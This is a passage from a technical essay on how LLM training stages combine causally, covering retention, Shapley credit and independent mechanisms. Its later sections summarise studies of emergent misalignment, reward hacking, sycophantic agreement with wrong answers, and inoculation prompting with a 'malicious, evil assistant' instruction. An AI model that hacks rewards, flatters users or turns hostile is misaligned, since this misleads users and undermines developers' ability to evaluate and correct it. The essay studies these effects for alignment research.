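Two models with billions of weights can differ in vastly more directions, and the test measures retention along only one of them. To learn what skipping stage A would have done, the developer therefore needs two starts that differ by stage A itself. A model brought to $\theta=0$ in another way, such as by fine-tuning the stage A checkpoint on corrections, might give a quite different $\hat\rho$. As the relearned Korean showed, a difference can also survive in the weights even when $\hat\rho$ is small.

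### Why credit does not add up

With the missing value filled in, one might hope to say how much each stage contributed to the finished model. Under partial retention, the four probabilities are:

| | Without stage B | With stage B |
|---|---|---|
| Without stage A | 0.500 | 0.321 |
| With stage A | 0.731 | 0.378 |

Stage A raises agreement by 0.231 on its own but by only 0.057 when stage B follows. Stage B lowers it by 0.179 on its own and by 0.353 after stage A. Suppose we credit each stage with the full pipeline's agreement minus the agreement without that stage. Stage A then gets 0.057 and stage B gets $-0.353$, which sum to $-0.297$ before rounding, but the two stages together change agreement by only $-0.122$.

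This happens because the stages interact. Much of stage B's effect comes from undoing stage A, so the effect is larger when there is more to undo. In log-odds, the interaction is $(\rho_B-1)$ times the immediate effect of stage A, or $-0.75$ here. If $\rho_B=1$, the interaction is zero, and stage A contributes 1 and stage B contributes $-1.5$ whether or not the other stage takes place. Even then, the contributions don't add up when measured as probabilities.

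An estimator can hide the interaction between stages. The one Zhang and colleagues derive in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* sums over single updates, so its estimate for two stages together is always the sum of its estimates for each. If we treat stages A and B as one update each, it gives 0.059 for A and $-0.353$ for B. By this estimate, skipping both stages would have raised agreement by 0.294, but the true figure is 0.122.

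The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, makes the credits add up by averaging. For two stages, it is the mean of a stage's effect without the other and its effect with the other:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[p(1,0)-p(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[p(1,1)-p(0,1)\big]$$

This gives stage A 0.144 and stage B $-0.266$, which sum to $-0.122$ as required. It divides the total change between the stages by introducing them in a random order and crediting each with the change it makes when introduced. The random order is used only to assign credit. Whenever both stages are present, stage A still runs first, so the calculation never uses $p$ with the stages reversed.

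That may be a fair way to divide responsibility between two teams, but it's a poor guide for a developer deciding whether to drop stage A, because agreement would then fall by 0.057, not 0.144. Like everything else here, the Shapley value also depends on the unobserved $p(0,1)$. Stage A's credit would be 0.116 with a fixed value for stage B and 0.213 with a constant shift. A five-stage pipeline has 32 subsets of stages, and some, such as preference training on a network with random weights, are hardly worth running.

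### Independent mechanisms and their exception

Everything so far assumes that $\rho_B$ and $c_B$ stay the same when the developer changes stage A. This is an instance of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As Kenton and colleagues state it, changing the mechanism of one variable leaves the mechanisms of all others unchanged, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. Their example is the law that relates altitude to temperature, which is the same in every country even though countries differ in how much high ground they have.

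Stages can interact without violating the principle. Under partial retention, stage B has a larger effect after stage A because its input is different, but it follows the same equation with or without stage A.

Kenton and colleagues argue that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that affects which decision rule would serve the agent best. The mouse on the ice learns a different rule when the ice becomes more slippery, so changing one mechanism changes another. Knowing the mouse's rule also reveals something about the ice, which contradicts the second part of the principle. Kenton and colleagues name data generated by reinforcement learning agents during training as a likely case. They still assume that mechanisms other than decision rules do not adapt for the sake of their consequences.

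One of their examples has two learners. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If actions start to have different consequences, the critic's best rule changes directly, and the actor's changes only because the critic's does. Changing one mechanism while holding all the others fixed reveals this structure. A change to the environment then affects the critic's rule, but it doesn't affect the actor's as long as the critic's is held fixed. The same procedure would show whether the mechanism of a later training stage depends on an earlier stage. The developer would change stage A, hold the rest of the pipeline fixed, and check whether stage B still follows the same equation.

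The developer is also an agent, and may adapt stage B to the result of stage A. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat will not adapt if somebody turns its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. Similarly, a developer who sees that stage A has made a model agreeable may hire stricter raters for stage B. The Olmo 3 team's filter on reinforcement learning prompts is an automatic version of such adaptation. Holding stage B's recipe fixed removes the dependence on stage A. If we instead want to know what the developer would have ended up with, we should include the adaptation by making $c_B$ and $\rho_B$ functions of stage A.

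### Emergent misalignment

Independence can also fail between two behaviours within one stage. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. This is evidence against treating a model's answers to coding requests and its answers to personal questions as two mechanisms that a stage can change separately.

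In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code and with examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. They also produced it with harmless data whose responses expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset had a closely matched control, such as popular tastes in place of odd ones, and training on the controls did not cause misalignment. The misalignment must therefore come from the content of the responses, not from fine-tuning as such.

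This kind of dependence differs from the exception that Kenton and colleagues describe. The model's answers to personal questions changed because the same weights produce both those answers and the coding answers, not because they adapted to any consequences. A causal model of the stage should therefore have arrows from the training data to the weights and from the weights to every behaviour of interest. Writing the stage as a soft intervention on coding answers alone would mispredict the answers to personal questions.

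In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why narrow fine-tuning changes some answers more than others. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow datasets and had other language models score the answers to 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harm. The models' internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the internal activity on training prompts and test prompts in similar directions. By one of their two measures of activity, the shifts were more alike when the prompts already had more in common before training.

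The 20–50% figure compares different questions put to one model, not different starting models, so it isn't evidence that the stage retains part of the starting behaviour. A stage that moves the score on each question to its own fixed value would fit the result just as well. The figure does count against the idea that fine-tuning pushes the answers to all questions to the same level, since the scores would then hardly vary.

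Their analysis of the training process is more informative about the dynamical account. In most cases, misalignment grew steadily as the loss on the narrow data fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss. For one model and one dataset of risky financial advice, the researchers also tried several learning-rate schedules, and none gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. So misalignment depends a good deal on how far training has gone, and may depend little on the path it took. This fits the idea that a stage moves a model gradually towards a target. But these runs shared a starting point, so they can't show how much of the effect of a different start would have remained after training.

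### Inoculation prompting

A developer can prevent much of this spread by adding one sentence to the training data. In a method they call inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples and left it out when they tested the model. Misalignment fell substantially for all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Sentences that did not mention the behaviour had no such effect, even one that closely resembled a working prompt.

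The method also separates traits that always occur together in the training data. When the researchers trained a model on Spanish answers written in capitals, it learned both traits. When they added an instruction to always speak Spanish to the training examples, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the data less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In terms of the running formula, suppose that a model shows some bad behaviour with log-odds of $-3$ ($p=0.047$), and that a stage closes three quarters of the distance to a target of 3. Without an inoculation prompt, the model ends at 1.5 ($p=0.818$). If a prompt already brings the model to 2, training moves it by only 0.75. If 80% of that movement carries over to ordinary prompts, the model ends at $-2.4$ on them ($p=0.083$).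 A weaker prompt that brings the model only to $-1$ would leave it at $-0.6$ on ordinary prompts ($p=0.354$).

If the stage instead added a constant 4.5 under whichever prompt the data contained, the model would end at 0.6 on ordinary prompts ($p=0.646$), however strongly the prompt brought out the behaviour. So if this explanation is right, prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should protect against it better when $\rho$ is below 1, but no better when $\rho$ is 1.

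Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship in *Inoculation Prompting*, a concurrent paper with the same main title as the one by Tan and colleagues. In a setting much like the running example, they trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the model praises and confirms it. Because the user was always right in training, the model also learned to confirm wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

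Across many prompts, they compared how strongly each one brought out the unwanted behaviour in the starting model with how well it worked as an inoculation:

| Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking in code (Mixtral) | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies | 0.69 |

These correlations are evidence that the size of the movement depends on the distance to the target, rather than being a constant shift. They don't distinguish partial retention from a fixed value, because both accounts predict this relationship. The comparisons also included neutral and unrelated instructions, so part of each correlation may reflect only the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts.

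One result doesn't fit the explanation. In Qwen 2, a base model, no inoculation prompt brought out any reward hacking before training, yet training with them still reduced it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues think the prompts had no effect at first because the model had not been instruction-tuned. Perhaps it learned to follow them early in fine-tuning, in which case its state partway through the stage would matter more than its starting point. In preliminary experiments, they also saw signs that inoculation weakens as training continues. They suspect that training overwrites the model's initial understanding of the prompt, which would be an example of retention falling as a stage gets longer.

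Tan and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment that bears more directly on how stages combine. In the first stage, they taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They also included examples in which it answered normally as a helpful assistant. In the second stage, they trained it on capitalised Spanish with one of the two names as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" protected against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The name prompts worked only after the first stage had taught the model what they meant.

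The first stage therefore changed the effect of the second stage, even though the examples of normal answers should have left the model's ordinary behaviour much as it was. So behaviour on ordinary prompts is not a sufficient summary of this model, and using it as the variable would make $c_B$ appear to depend on stage A. If the variable is the weights, the second stage can be the same mechanism in both cases, and the model's associations with the two names are part of that mechanism's input.

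### The same reinforcement learning after different pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, came closer to a test with several starting points. They trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each stage contained. A program generated a network of quantities that depend on each other, then turned it into a word problem, for instance about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if the intermediate steps were also correct.

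In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 20 operations in context A, but only two-operation problems in context B. The researchers varied the share of context B in the pretraining data, then trained every model with the same reinforcement learning recipe on 200,000 samples split evenly between the two contexts. Models with 0% or 0.1% of context B in pretraining failed to transfer their skills to it, while those with 1% could solve context B problems with as many as 20 operations. The gain was up to 60%, measured by pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct.

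The same reinforcement learning recipe led to very different results from different starts, which rules out a fixed value in this setting. It does not rule out a constant shift, even though the stage did a great deal for some models and little for others, because a constant shift in log-odds can look like a threshold. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 6 to the log-odds of a correct answer. A model that starts at a success rate of 1% ends at 80%, and one that starts at one in a million ends at 0.04%. Telling this apart from a stage that amplifies differences ($\rho>1$) would require precise success rates from before the stage, which are hard to measure when they are close to zero. Amplification is plausible here, as in the on-policy example of the previous section.

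The researchers also kept pretraining fixed and varied the reinforcement learning data. The model had learned problems with 2 to 10 operations and almost never solved any with more than 14. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what it had learned, improved pass@128 on the harder problems by up to 42%. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the success rate of single attempts but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. The choice of measure therefore affects the two-start test too, because two models near the top of a scale will end up close together whatever the stage retains. A developer who tested only easy problems could wrongly conclude that $\rho=0$.

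In a third experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, using most of the computation for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best success rate on single attempts. On harder problems, a larger share of reinforcement learning did better, and combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. These results are useful for planning a pipeline, but they don't provide a retention factor for either stage, because giving more computation to one meant giving less to the other. Mid-training also came first in every combination, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order mattered.
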